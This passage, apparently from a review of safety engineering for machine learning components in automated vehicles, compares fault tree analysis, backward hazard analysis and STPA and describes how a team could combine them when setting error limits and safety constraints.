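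Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, work forward from the component, sorting its hazardous outputs by whether developers expected them and whether they were accurate. The accurate ones are more interesting for backward hazard analysis. If roadworks have moved a lane, a network may measure the distance to the old markings perfectly and steer the car into the car beside it. As with the free space beside the school, an error limit would not prevent this. A forward review gives analysts a good chance to notice that the component is measuring the wrong thing.

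### Choosing and combining methods

There is little direct evidence on which method works best. Czarnecki and Kuwajima, Zeller, Hong and colleagues, and Senczyszyn and colleagues each demonstrate their own approach, but none gives the same system to separate teams using different methods. Patel and colleagues compare methods that support SOTIF in their literature review, which cannot replace such an experiment. A useful experiment would record which hazards each team found, how many hours it spent, and whether its requirements prevented crashes in simulation. No such results are available here, so the comparison below rests on how the methods work and on individual examples.

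| | Fault tree analysis | Backward hazard analysis | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One unwanted event | One hazardous behaviour in a defined situation | Losses and hazards for the whole system |
| Output | Combinations of causes | Limit on error patterns at an ML component | Unsafe control actions, their causes and safety constraints |
| Treatment of time | None in the ordinary form; order of events in some extensions | Number, length and position of errors | "Too early", "too late", "stopped too soon", without durations |
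| Treatment of people | Human error as an event | Usually left out or covered by an assumption | Operators, managers and regulators as controllers |
| Numbers produced | Probability of the top event | Durations, error counts and permitted rates | None |
| Effort | Three work months for 6,000 lines of nuclear shutdown software | A model for each situation, rechecked when the planner or tracker changes | Much expert time; lists grow quickly |

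The three methods can be combined fairly easily. A team could begin with STPA, because a hazard that nobody has listed will not get an error limit. Most of the unsafe actions STPA finds will need a design change, a procedure or better training. The backward derivation is worth the effort for unsafe actions that depend on how an ML component's errors develop over time, such as a planner releasing the brakes because the detector has stopped detecting a vehicle. A fault tree can then combine the resulting error rate with the failure rates of brakes, sensors and computers.

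The STPA team should also use the results of the derivation. If the derivation assumes that an operator will take over within two seconds, the team should add that as a constraint and ask what could violate it, such as a distracting phone or a staffing decision.

A small project may not need all three methods. For a simple machine that can stop safely at any moment, a fault tree and a cautious limit on single errors may be enough. If one end-to-end network drives a car, the derivation stops at the vehicle's behaviour, so the team has to rely more on STPA, an independent checker and tests of the whole vehicle.
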